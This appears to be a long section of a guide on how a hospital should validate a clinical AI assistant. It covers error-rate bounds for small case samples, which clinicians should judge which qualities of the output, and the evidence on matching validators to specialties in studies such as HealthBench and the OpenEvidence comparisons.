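The hospital decides to review 200 recommendations and draws them in proportion to volume, so the sample contains 10 obstetric cases. Suppose the validators find no errors in those 10. To see how little this proves, let $p$ be the true error rate in obstetrics. If the cases are independent, the chance that $n$ of them in a row are all correct is

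$$(1-p)^n$$

When $p$ is large, a clean run is unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 10 cases this gives $1 - 0.05^{0.1} \approx 0.26$. The assistant could be wrong about one pregnant woman in four and still have a 5% chance of passing the review without an error.

| Specialty | Cases in the sample | Upper bound after zero errors |
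|---|---|---|
| General medicine | 80 | 3.7% |
| Cardiology | 50 | 5.8% |
| Infectious disease | 40 | 7.2% |
| Nephrology | 20 | 13.9% |
| Obstetrics | 10 | 25.9% |
| All five together | 200 | 1.5% |

A supplier would want to advertise the figure in the last row. It is correct, but it can look good even when the obstetric advice is terrible. Obstetrics makes up 5% of the output, so a 26% error rate there adds only 1.3 percentage points to the overall rate.

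*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a well-known shortcut for this calculation. After $n$ operations without a complication, the upper bound on the risk is about $3/n$. The paper gives this rule for $n$ above 30. With 10 cases the shortcut gives 30%, so the exact formula is better for domains with few cases.

#### How many cases are enough

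Suppose the hospital wants to rule out an error rate above 3% in obstetrics. Solving the same equation for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.97} \approx 98.4$$

The validators therefore need 99 cases without an error, which is about two months of obstetric output. Meeting the same standard in all five domains would take 495 cases.

This calculation assumes that the validator catches every error, so the number of cases needed depends on the validator's expertise. If a validator without obstetric experience misses half the errors, finding none in 10 cases is compatible with a true error rate of 52%, and ruling out a 3% error rate takes 199 cases. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, and ten recommendations about the same three women provide much less evidence than ten about different women.

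A zero-error rule can fail good software. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% would get through 99 cases without an error only 37% of the time. If the hospital allows one error, it needs 157 cases to rule out the same 3% error rate. It must choose the rule before the review starts, because adding cases after a failure gives the software a second chance to pass, which the 95% figure does not account for.

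Some statisticians would object to this approach. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should include what they already know about a risk and that deliberately conservative 95% bounds can lead to worse decisions later. This objection is fair when the hospital has good earlier data, such as results for the same version at a similar hospital. But to bring 10 clean cases below the 3% bound, the earlier evidence would have to count for as much as about 89 clean cases. Nearly all the reassurance would then come from the earlier evidence, and a supplier has a strong incentive to be optimistic about it.

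#### What to do about obstetrics

The hospital could oversample obstetrics by reviewing all 50 obstetric recommendations from one month and fewer from general medicine. If reviewers found no errors, the upper bound on the obstetric error rate would fall to 5.8%. To calculate an overall error rate, the hospital would have to weight each domain's rate by its share of the system's real output, because a raw average would give obstetrics too much weight.

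Pooling two months would provide 100 cases, just enough for the 3% target. This works only if the software stays the same, since 50 error-free answers from an old version are weak evidence about the new one.

Obstetricians could also write extra cases. Written cases are the best way to test emergencies that may not occur in a given month, such as a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. But they don't estimate the error rate in ordinary use, because invented patients tend to be tidier than real ones and a set full of emergencies is harder than a normal week's cases. The hospital should report written cases separately instead of adding them to the 50 real ones to reach 100.

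The last option is to block the domain, so that the assistant declines to advise on pregnant patients and directs the user to the obstetric team. This seems best for this hospital at launch, and it would remove only 5% of recommendations. The assistant can run silently on obstetric cases for two months while obstetricians review its output and write cases for the worst emergencies.

Even 99 error-free cases would not show that fatal errors are rare enough. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need 2,995 error-free cases, or about five years of obstetric output. For errors that serious, it has to rely on written cases, fixed safety rules in the software and the clinician at the bedside.

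### HealthBench and its physicians

OpenAI has the largest physician groups in this field, but readers can learn little from the number of specialties about who judged what. For the original HealthBench, released in 2025, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The test has 5,000 realistic conversations, each with a rubric written by the physicians, and covers 26 specialties and 49 languages. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* still described a network of more than 260 physicians with the same spread of countries, languages and specialties.

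The 26 specialties and 60 countries make 1,560 possible combinations. If each physician has one specialty and one country, at least 1,298 of those combinations have no physician. An obstetrician presumably took part, but a hospital in one of the 60 countries can't infer that an obstetrician from its own country judged the obstetric questions.

The public grading data also do not show that specialists judged the items in their own fields. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The data identify physicians only by anonymous codes, so they guessed each physician's specialty from the kinds of question that person graded. On average, the most common specialty made up only 42% of a physician's questions, which suggests that physicians often graded across fields. However, a language model assigned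 the specialty labels, and many questions could fit several. They found no effect of grading within one's own specialty on disagreement, but they call the test underpowered, so specialty may still matter.

In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, a researcher familiar with MedHELM describes HealthBench as focused on situations outside health systems. That focus makes it a weak substitute for testing advice on a hospital ward.

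The 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, is closer to clinicians' work. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), an educational review for clinicians, reports that 190 physicians from 50 countries contributed and that OpenAI selected 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates. One physician wrote each conversation and its rubric, another reviewed them, and a final adjudication settled ambiguities. The review mentions specialty matching only for the physicians who wrote the human answers used for comparison, not for those who wrote, reviewed or adjudicated the tasks.

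The tasks span 28 specialties, but ten account for 57.7% of the total. The other 18 share about 222 tasks, or roughly 12 each, barely more than the 10 obstetric cases in the example. The mix also doesn't match ordinary use. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from physicians trying to make the models fail, and that OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. This suits a difficult test, but a hospital should not use those proportions to estimate its own volumes.

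The same problem is easier to see in smaller projects. *PhysicianBench* (2026) has 100 tasks from 21 subspecialties but a panel of only 11 physicians, so some tasks had no reviewer from their own subspecialty unless several panel members had more than one. *LiveClin* (2026) matched cases to specialists when it measured physician performance, but its group of 78 included only one nephrologist, so it could not measure agreement between nephrologists.

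### Cases that don't fit a row

Rare diseases can't each have a row, so it is more practical to give each specialty one, such as "rare kidney disease in adults". Random sampling is useless for a condition that the hospital sees once a year, but a referral centre can supply past cases with confirmed diagnoses. Unpublished cases are preferable, because published case reports may have been in a language model's training data. In most hospitals the assistant should only have to recognize that a case is unusual and recommend referral. Testing a full treatment plan requires people who know the disease, like the tumour team whose decisions served as the standard in the gut-cancer study.

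Patients with several conditions need their own row. In *InclusionMed*, tasks that involved several body systems had a median score of 42.2, the lowest of 14 categories, and even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored only 55.4. For example, a pregnant woman on dialysis may have an infected catheter. An antibiotic may suit the infection, and its dose may suit her kidneys, but the drug may harm the fetus. If her case is filed under infectious disease, it won't appear in the obstetric row. Test cases for the row on patients with several conditions should have safe answers that depend on two conditions at once.

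Users will still ask questions outside the declared scope. The hospital has to decide how the assistant should respond, usually by declining and naming the right service, and then test that it does so. A few paediatric cases would show whether an assistant for adults refuses to calculate a child's dose. Relying on the model to ask about a patient's age or pregnancy is risky, because gathering and clarifying information had the lowest median pass rate (66.1%) of the eight qualities the InclusionMed team compared. The software should take such facts from the patient's record where it can and stop if they are missing.

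The hospital should also count these questions. If 80 a month concern children, more than the total for the obstetric row, the scope statement no longer describes how people use the assistant. The hospital can add a paediatric row and find paediatricians to validate the answers, or it can enforce the block.

### When to redraw the list

The Coalition for Health AI asks teams to revisit their risk summaries before a pilot, before full deployment and at regular intervals afterwards. Those are good times to review the list of domains as well, but some changes shouldn't wait for the next scheduled review:

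- The software takes on a new task, such as calculating doses when it previously only named drugs.
- A new profession starts using it. ChatGPT for Clinicians, for example, is open to pharmacists and physician assistants as well as physicians, and pharmacists probably ask more about dosing.
- It moves to a new patient group, hospital, country or language.
- The mix of questions shifts, as it would if the maternity unit adopted the assistant and obstetric volume tripled.
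- Someone reports harm, or a near miss, in a kind of case that no row describes.

When the underlying model is updated, users ask the same questions at first, so the list's rows can stay the same. But the old scores no longer count, and the run of error-free cases restarts from zero. A new guideline has the same effect on the rows it covers, because answers that were correct before may now be wrong. If a model update adds an ability that changes what users ask, the hospital needs a new list as well as new tests.

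Each version of the list should carry a date and the software's version number. A validator's approval covers only the rows and software she reviewed, and without those details nobody can tell later whether she reviewed a particular domain, such as obstetrics.

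## Set the qualifications for each validation task

A hospital's list of domains shows which fields of medicine its validators have to cover, but a single row may still need several people. In the dialysis row, for example, the assistant recommends doses for adults with kidney failure. A nephrologist can judge whether the drug suits the patient, a pharmacist can check it against the patient's other medicines, and a dialysis nurse knows whether the unit can give it during a session. If the assistant also writes a note for the patient, the hospital has to ask patients whether they understand it.

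### Match the validator to the quality

The hospital should therefore choose each validator according to the quality that person will judge. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this rule in AQAT:RoB, a form for rating the risk of bias in studies where people score a language model's answers to medical questions. One of the form's nine items covers how researchers selected evaluators and assigned them to particular qualities. Physicians can judge accuracy, but patients lack the expertise to do so. Patients should judge empathy and readability, because a physician may not react as a patient would. The choice of laypeople also matters, because readability scores from people with advanced degrees may not hold for the general public.

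The rule rests on expert opinion. A panel of 19 people, including eight clinicians and two patient partners, helped develop the form. Four physicians then tried it on 16 studies, with two rating each study, and agreed on 86.1% of the ratings (kappa 0.70). Different readers can evidently apply the form similarly, but the pilot did not test whether studies with well-matched evaluators reach more accurate conclusions.

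Tam and colleagues had already proposed in 2024 that evaluators should be representative of the people who will use the model. This simpler rule is part of QUEST, the evaluation framework they derived from their review. It can conflict with the need for expertise. Junior doctors who use the hospital's assistant at night are the right people to say whether its advice is clear and practical, but they can't vouch for advice they would need help to check. Ye and colleagues want the choice of evaluators to reflect both real-world use and the expertise needed to judge each quality. A hospital can do this by having users score clarity and usefulness while experts score accuracy and harm.

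In QUEST's triage example, emergency physicians and nurses score the model's empathy as well as its accuracy and potential for harm. If patients were going to read the output, they should be the ones to score its empathy. Only staff will read it, so the team could probably drop the empathy item.

Neither framework fully lists which profession should judge what, so the remaining assignments have to be based on the work each profession does. Pharmacists check doses and interactions every day, so they are natural validators for both, though a prescriber should still judge whether the drug is the right choice. Nurses should judge advice on nursing care, such as how often to turn a patient who can't move, because a physician may never have done that work. Esmaeilzadeh (2025), in *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings*, chose primary-care physicians to judge cases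 involving several organ systems because of their broad knowledge. A generalist is well placed to notice that a treatment for one condition will make another worse, even if she needs a specialist to suggest an alternative.

Tam and colleagues give an example of a mixed team evaluating a hypothetical tool that summarizes emergency notes. The team has four physicians, two nurses and a pharmacist, but no patients, because only clinicians will read the summaries. They also advise planning an evaluation for each use of a model. If the same model summarizes emergency notes and answers patients' questions in primary care, approval for the first use shouldn't count towards approval for the second.

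### What researchers do in practice

Most researchers use a much narrower group. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged a model's answers. It classed 26 as clinical, meaning the model supported clinicians' work, and 45 as public health, which mostly meant information for patients and the public.

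| Who judged the answers | Clinical studies | Public health studies |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians from one specialty | 19 | 32 |
| Clinicians from several specialties | 3 | 2 |
| Clinicians and non-clinicians together | 0 | 9 |
| Non-clinicians only | 2 | 1 |
| Not specified | 2 | 1 |

A panel of clinicians from one specialty may be enough if all the questions belong to that specialty, but it is a poor choice for a hospital assistant that covers five specialties. Yang and colleagues warn that a single-specialty panel can favour its own specialty's view of a problem, although real clinical decisions often involve several professions.

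They also found that some researchers had clinicians score qualities such as comprehensibility and empathy, which patients are better placed to judge. Their two examples, on Kawasaki disease and on ear, nose and throat questions, come from the public health group, so they don't show that the clinical researchers made the same mistake. Clinicians are the right judges of clarity when a clinician will read the output.

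More worryingly, evaluators scored the potential for harm in only 2 of the 26 studies, and checked whether the advice was current in only 2. Well-qualified validators can't make up for a rubric that omits the most important question. The review covers studies published up to July 2025, so practice may have improved since.

### Three panels compared

#### Four generalists and two specialists

Esmaeilzadeh had six clinicians score 90 answers from three models to five written cases. Four of the clinicians were primary-care physicians, because most of the cases were typical of primary care. A cardiologist was added for the case of a 45-year-old man with chest pressure on exertion. A geriatrician was added for the cases of a 72-year-old man with diabetes, kidney disease and heart failure, and an 89-year-old with dementia whose family disagreed about a feeding tube. All six clinicians had at least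 seven years' experience, and none had written the cases.

This is the best-reasoned panel of the three because its members were chosen to suit the cases. It was well equipped to judge diagnosis, heart risk and the care of older patients, but weaker on the diabetic patient's drugs. He had episodes of low blood sugar and failing kidneys, and the panel had no pharmacist or nephrologist.

The clinicians also scored communication and empathy, the category where the models did worst and the clinicians agreed least. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers and not from raters or noise, was 0.84 for diagnostic accuracy but 0.72 for this category. That is slightly below the 0.75 that Esmaeilzadeh had set as acceptable. Relatives who had faced a decision about a feeding tube would have been better judges of whether an answer was kind.

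A hospital that copied this panel would have to decide how much weight to give each member's score. If it averaged the six scores, the cardiologist's would count for only a sixth of the result, even on chest pain.

#### Brazilian clinicians who can prescribe

In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, Reis, Albergaria and colleagues (2026) tested three models that wrote instructions to go with a prescription. Evaluators had to work in Brazil's public health system and have legal authority to prescribe, a group that in primary care includes physicians, dentists and nurses. The researchers sent 1,111 invitations and recruited 62 evaluators. Of the 16 cases, ten were for physicians, three for nurses and three for dentists.

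Authority to prescribe is a sensible minimum here, because prescribers would approve the instructions in practice. The prescribers who reviewed the outputs worked in a copy of the national record system, with its own list of drugs. They were well placed to judge whether the instructions were safe and fitted the prescription, and they flagged at least 15 of each model's 66 outputs as liable to lead to incorrect use.

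The panel could not establish whether patients would understand the instructions, because prescribers rather than patients scored them for clarity and simple language. Reis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how the instructions worked for people of different ages, education or health literacy. Pharmacists, who often explain medicines to patients, were also not eligible for the panel.

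The evaluators' median confidence that they could assess each case was 100 out of 100. Yet when six of them scored one model's instructions for the same case, the standard deviation of their scores was 86% of the mean. Some of that spread may come from differences in the instructions, since each evaluator wrote a prescription before the model generated the text. Even so, a hospital shouldn't accept a validator's confidence as proof of competence.

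#### A menstrual-health panel with medical students

In *Menstrual Health Education Using a Specialized Large Language Model in India*, Adhikary, Motiyani and colleagues (2025) built a model that answers questions about menstruation. Three groups rated it out of 5. "Context sensitivity" here means how well the model responds to a conversation's emotional tone.

| Group | Correctness | Understandability | Context sensitivity |
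|---|---|---|---|
| Three final-year medical students, two physician assistants and a sexual health therapist | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Five experienced doctors and seven postgraduate trainees | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 200 volunteer users | 4.1 | 4.7 | 3.9 |

The first group had no qualified doctor, and its correctness score was closer to the users' than to that of the doctors and postgraduate trainees. This fits the idea that people with less medical training miss more errors, but the evidence is weak because the first group read answers to set questions, while the other two held conversations with the model. Testing by the doctors and trainees exposed specific faults, including outdated World Health Organization guidance on iron supplements. Another answer, about using menstrual cups during an infection, left out the medical reasons not to use one.

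The first group could reasonably judge everyday advice on periods and hygiene, and the therapist's experience in health education was useful for judging tone. But the group had no gynaecologist, so it was poorly equipped to recognize bad advice about a rare cause of bleeding.

In some culturally sensitive cases, the group's members preferred the model's answer to the reference answer. This is hard to interpret because medical professionals wrote the reference answers without consulting other sources. The model's answers may have been better, or the group may have liked how they were written. People who write reference answers need the same expertise as those who judge accuracy, and should consult the current guideline as they write.

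The users poorly represented the public that the model is meant to reach. Of the 200, 93% had at least an undergraduate education and only ten lived in rural areas. Their score of 4.7 for understandability is encouraging for graduates in cities, but it is weak evidence about girls in village schools. Ye and colleagues warn about this kind of result.

### Experience, local knowledge and language

#### Seniority and recent practice

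Esmaeilzadeh chose seven years as a sign of mature judgement beyond specialist training. The Brazilian evaluators had a median of five years in the country's primary-care system, and the two physician assistants in the menstrual-health study had at least three years in reproductive health. These figures reflect how researchers chose people or whom they managed to recruit, and are not evidence that a validator becomes reliable after a certain number of years.

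Seniority helps most in judging harm, because an experienced clinician has seen treatments go wrong in ways that textbooks barely mention. It matters less for checking whether an answer follows a written guideline, which a careful junior doctor can do well.

Recent practice deserves at least as much weight as seniority. Only someone with current knowledge would notice an error like the faulty iron guidance. The hospital should ask when a candidate last treated the kind of patient in the relevant row, and how often they treat such patients. A department head with thirty years' experience who now spends most of her week in meetings may be a worse choice than a colleague who runs the clinic.

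#### Guidelines, drug supply and language

Esmaeilzadeh's cases reflect North American practice and ethics, so the panel's scores only weakly support using the same models in Brazil. A foreign expert might approve a recommendation for a drug that a Brazilian clinic can't get. Even within a country, a validator needs to know the hospital's own antibiotic policy and which tests its laboratory can run overnight. If the best expert works elsewhere, the hospital can give her this information and pair her with a local clinician.

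The validator also has to read the output in the language the user will see. Someone who works from a translation may miss an ambiguous instruction that the translator corrected without saying so. Ye and colleagues warn that questions translated from English may differ from those native speakers would ask. Validating patient materials takes more than fluency, because a doctor who is fluent in Portuguese may still use words that her patients don't know.

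### Training in the system's typical failures

Medical experience prepares validators for the mistakes that people make, such as forgetting a patient's allergy. Language models can also make errors that a doctor is unlikely to make, such as fluently describing a drug, guideline or citation that does not exist. The clinicians in Esmaeilzadeh's study had no specific training in such errors. He acknowledges that they may have missed some, so the true rate of critical safety problems could be higher than the reported 12.2% of answers.

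He lists five skills that such training would need to cover:

- checking the model's claims against medical databases and literature;
- recognizing invented drugs, guidelines and references;
- judging whether the model's confidence fits the strength of the evidence;
- noticing when the model gives advice beyond what its training covered;
- spotting mistakes with statistics and clinical prediction rules.

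The first two are the easiest to teach and probably the most useful. A validator can look up every drug and reference in a few sample answers, some of which contain known fabrications. The fourth is much harder because a clinician usually can't tell what data a commercial model was trained on. She can still learn where the maker says the product should not be used.

Training also has to cover the rubric. In QUEST's example of emergency notes, the evaluators receive two hours of training, score ten outputs, and then discuss their disagreements. A hospital could use the same session to teach the system's typical failures. The hospital should prepare new examples when the software changes, since a new version may fail differently.

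### Independence from the developer

A validator with the right expertise can still have a reason to score generously. The clearest conflicts are a salary from the developer, shares in the company, or payment that depends on the result. Others are less obvious. Adhikary and colleagues recruited both clinical groups through professional or personal contacts. They paid nobody, which removed one motive for a favourable score, but a friend of the team may still want the project to succeed. A hospital doctor who persuaded the board to buy the software has a similar conflict.

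Blinding the raters doesn't make an evaluation independent if the developer controls everything else. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, the physicians did not know which model had written each answer, but the developer, John Snow Labs, had created the 500 test cases and chosen the three criteria. The physicians preferred the company's small model to GPT-4o 45% to 92% more often. The result may well be right, and blinding made it harder for raters to favour the company, but it can't correct for tasks or criteria that happen to suit the company's model.

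The Alberta form has a gap because it does not score conflicts of interest. Ye and colleagues moved them from the scored items to "additional considerations" after peer review, with their panel's unanimous support. They reasoned that a conflict may lead to bias but is not itself a distinct mechanism of bias. That is fair, but a study can then have a low risk of bias on every scored item even if the developer's employees were the evaluators. Ye and colleagues still want researchers to disclose conflicts and reduce them where possible. They also note that companies have cited peer-reviewed evaluations as proof that their models were "independently audited".

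A hospital should choose the validators and the test cases itself, pay the validators a fixed fee, and keep the original scores. It should also ask them about consulting work, research grants and earlier payments from the developer. In a rare disease, every expert may have worked with the developer. Excluding them all would leave nobody who understands the disease, so it is better to disclose the connection and have an unconnected specialist from a related field review the same cases.

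### The case for and against trainees

The word "trainee" covers people with very different abilities. A final-year medical student is not yet a doctor. A resident is a doctor who is training in a specialty, and a fellow has usually finished that training and is learning a narrower field. In QUEST's emergency example, three of the four physicians are residents or fellows.

Trainees are worth including because they may be among the main users of the software, especially at night, and can say whether its advice makes sense to someone at their level. They have often studied the current guidelines recently, and they are easier to recruit. Tam and colleagues found that studies of clinical decision support had a median of two evaluators, the lowest of any application, and suggest that this may be because qualified people are expensive and scarce.

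The main objection is that a trainee may need the advice she is supposed to check. If she doesn't know the right treatment, a fluent explanation can easily persuade her. A student on an obstetrics rotation has probably never managed severe pre-eclampsia alone, so she has little basis for judging whether it is safe to send a woman home. Agreement between trainees offers little reassurance, because people at the same stage of training may have the same gaps in knowledge. A resident may also hesitate to reject software that her department head has championed.

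Trainees are best used to judge clarity and usefulness, and to compare answers with a checklist that senior clinicians wrote. Residents near the end of training could also score accuracy for common conditions if a senior clinician reviews any answers they are unsure about and a sample of those they approve. Medical students should not have the final word on accuracy or harm.

### Minimum and preferred qualifications

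These qualifications combine the published advice and examples above. They are not an official standard, and local law may require more. Every validator should also be fluent in the language of the output, complete training on the software and its typical failures, and declare any interests.

| Task | Minimum | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the accuracy and harm of a diagnosis or treatment | A licensed clinician who currently treats the condition in the same patient group | A senior clinician who also knows the local guidelines and has no ties to the developer |
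| Check drug interactions and doses | A pharmacist, or a prescriber who regularly manages these drugs | A clinical pharmacist from the relevant unit, working with a prescriber |
| Judge nursing care | A registered nurse who currently works in the same kind of setting | An experienced nurse from the unit that will use the software |
| Judge advice for patients with several conditions | A generalist in current practice | A generalist with a pharmacist, and a specialist for any condition that changes the treatment |
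| Judge clarity and usefulness for clinicians | A member of the profession that will use the software | Users from every relevant profession, including trainees |
| Judge readability and empathy for patients | People from the intended patient group | Patients and carers of different ages and levels of education, including people who find reading difficult |
| Write reference answers | A clinician qualified to judge accuracy, with the current guideline at hand | Specialists who agree on the answers before they see any output and do not score it |

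## Decide where a matching specialist is needed

Specialty matching means giving each output to a validator who practises in the specialty it concerns. It is expensive because nephrologists and obstetricians are harder to recruit than general physicians, and a hospital whose AI assistant covers five specialties may need several validators in each. The expense is justified only if specialists judge outputs more accurately than other doctors do, which researchers have rarely tested.

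### A large study with matched specialists

Feng and colleagues collected the largest set of matched ratings, which they call Real-POCQi, short for "real-world point-of-care queries". The questions came from OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' clinical questions. The researchers took 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, all asked between 7 and 14 June 2026. They left out follow-up questions, questions in other languages and requests for tasks such as translation. Half of the sampled questions contained information about a patient. A language model reworded each one slightly to remove identifying details.

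OpenEvidence then emailed a survey to 12,000 US physicians. Each physician got up to 18 random questions from her specialty, as listed in the national provider registry. For each question she saw two unlabelled answers side by side, from two systems picked at random out of four: OpenEvidence and the general-purpose models GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. She compared the answers for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". About two-thirds of the physicians saw only the text, and the main results come from them. The rest also saw citations, which might have revealed which system wrote each answer.

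In total, 149 physicians in 36 states made 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions from 30 specialties. For each system, the researchers calculated a win difference:

$$\text{win difference} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

A system would score 100% if it won every comparison and 0% if it won as often as it lost. The table gives the results for accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column counts only verdicts of "much better" and treats "somewhat better" as a tie.

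| System | Win difference for accuracy | Counting only "much better" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 24.7% (18.4 to 30.8) | 9.6% (5.4 to 13.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5% (−9.3 to 6.3) | 2.8% (−2.1 to 7.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1% (−9.5 to 5.3) | 0.2% (−4.9 to 5.3) |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1% (−29.1 to −13.3) | −12.6% (−18.1 to −7.3) |

OpenEvidence also came first on the other four qualities, with win differences from 26% to 39%. Its lead in accuracy is clear, but much of that lead comes from answers that physicians considered only somewhat better. When only strong preferences count, its interval overlaps with Claude's.

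The specialists may also have rewarded length. Every system won on accuracy more often than it lost when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5, which came last, wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Longer answers may contain more correct detail, but some specialists may have marked short answers down for accuracy when they were only incomplete.

Matching did not make the physicians agree closely. Two physicians rating the same pair of answers were within one point of each other 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the quality being rated. Chance could account for much of this agreement. About 40% of the verdicts in the accuracy comparisons between OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 were ties. If two raters each chose "about equal" 40% of the time, each "somewhat better" option 20% and each "much better" option 10%, they would be within one point of each other 66% of the time by chance.

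Weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for verifiability. Feng and colleagues call the four higher values "moderate to high", but they are well below the 0.7 that Tam and colleagues suggest aiming for. It is harder to agree on which of two decent answers is better than on whether one answer is dangerous. Even so, a hospital shouldn't treat one matched specialist's opinion as final.

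#### Who ran the survey and who answered it

OpenEvidence, whose product won, ran the survey, paid the physicians and helped write the data collection plan. The researchers took sensible precautions. None of them is affiliated with the company, the statistician analyzed the data without knowing which system was which, and anyone can download the questions, answers and ratings.

These precautions can't correct for who chose to answer. Only 1.2% of the physicians contacted completed the survey, and just over half of these respondents had an OpenEvidence account. OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 34% among account holders and 23% among the others, so familiarity may have helped it but doesn't explain the whole result.

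The questions may also have favored OpenEvidence, since doctors may send it the kinds of question it answers well. The physicians also rated answers to 187 questions from HealthBench, and on those OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy fell to 14% (interval 3% to 25%).

The ratings are weak evidence about any single specialty. On average, each specialty had about five physicians and 39 comparisons, which is six or seven for each possible pair of systems. The median comparison took about two minutes. A specialist can spot a familiar mistake in that time but can't check many references.

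Every physician in the study was a matching specialist, which is its main weakness for a hospital deciding whether to pay for matching. The study shows what specialists preferred but not whether general physicians would have preferred something else.

### A conflicting study without known matching

On 12 June 2026, four days before the first survey emails went out, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published nearly the opposite result. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes their work and the argument that followed. They compared two specialized tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models. At first they used questions from HealthBench and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and had three AI models judge the answers. After criticism from peer reviewers, they added 100 real questions from physicians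 and recruited 12 physicians to rate the answers without knowing which system wrote them. The general-purpose models did better than the specialized tools.

The two studies differ in many ways besides whether the reviewers were specialists, as the accounts by Spichak and by Feng and colleagues show. Comparing them therefore does not establish that the 12 physicians missed what specialists would have seen.

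| | Feng and colleagues | Oermann's group |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 620, asked on OpenEvidence | 100, asked on an organization's ChatGPT service |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Specialized tools | OpenEvidence | OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI |
| Physicians | 149 in 36 states | 12 at one institution |
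| Specialty matching | Yes | None known |
| Amount of rating | 1.9 comparisons per question on average | Three physicians per answer |
| Method | Two answers side by side, on a five-point preference scale | One answer at a time, on a four-point scale with a rubric |
| Qualities | Accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability, completeness | Correctness, clarity, completeness, safety |
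| Possible conflict of interest | OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians | OpenEvidence alleges that the researchers were building a competing product; Oermann says they disclosed relevant interests |
| Public material | All questions, answers and ratings | The rubric and sample questions |

Some of these differences probably contributed to the gap between the results. Feng and colleagues asked about sources and verifiability, which should favour a tool built around medical literature, while Oermann's group asked about clarity, which should favour a fluent chatbot. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took part in neither study, told Spichak that the overall style of rating would favour the general-purpose models for that reason. But both groups of physicians also rated correctness and completeness, so the choice of qualities doesn't fully explain the gap.

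Newer general-purpose models don't fully explain the difference either, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies. OpenEvidence may have changed between the studies. Its smaller lead on HealthBench questions suggests that the source of the questions matters, although the two intervals overlap.

Feng and colleagues also had language models judge the same pairs of answers, and the models generally picked the same winner as the specialists. This weakens the case that matching caused the conflict. If judges with no specialty could pick OpenEvidence, unmatched physicians might have done so too. Testing this would require giving the same answers to matched and unmatched physicians and keeping everything else the same.

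### Comparing specialists and other physicians directly

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, made a small comparison of this kind. Senior physicians wrote nine cases in fields such as orthopaedics, neurology and cardiology. For each case, six language models and three physicians questioned a simulated patient, then proposed a diagnosis and the principles of treatment. Another 37 physicians scored the results from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Each rated at least three cases, some in their own specialty and some outside it.

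Specialists tended to give slightly lower scores, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was for completeness of treatment, where the specialists' average was 0.76 standard deviations lower ($p = 0.071$). The differences for accuracy and completeness of the diagnosis were below 0.2 standard deviations.

A study this small can miss a large effect. Although 37 physicians took part, the published test result ($t = -2.08$, $p = 0.071$) fits about eight degrees of freedom, as a paired comparison across nine cases would have. Such a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, and it would miss a true difference of 0.76 standard deviations about half the time. The result is compatible with no difference and with one twice as large as the one observed.

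This result could also be due to chance. With seven independent comparisons and no real differences, at least one would reach a p value of 0.071 or lower about 40% of the time. The seven ratings were correlated, so the actual probability is lower, but still too high to ignore.

The design may also have hidden some of the benefit of expertise. The physicians saw a reference answer next to each analysis, so a non-specialist could compare the proposed diagnosis with the correct one. This might explain why the two groups scored diagnosis almost identically. Deciding whether a treatment plan leaves out something important takes more judgement, even with a reference answer. A hospital that gives its validators reference answers may therefore need fewer specialists to score outputs, but it will need specialists to write the answers.

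Physicians who worked through the cases outside their specialty tended to rank last, below nearly all the language models. This is another reason to be careful with unmatched validators. A doctor who would do worse than the software on a case is poorly placed to catch its mistakes, even though criticizing a plan is easier than writing one.

#### Strict internists or weak answers

Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*, also suspected that physicians are stricter in their own field. In a competition they ran at a US university, 34 people put health questions to four language models that are now old. Nine board-certified physicians rated the 212 answers from 0 to 5. The median validity score was 4 in most specialties but 3 in internal medicine, neurology and dermatology. The researchers suggested that the physicians, most of whom were internists,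 had judged internal medicine more strictly because they knew it better.

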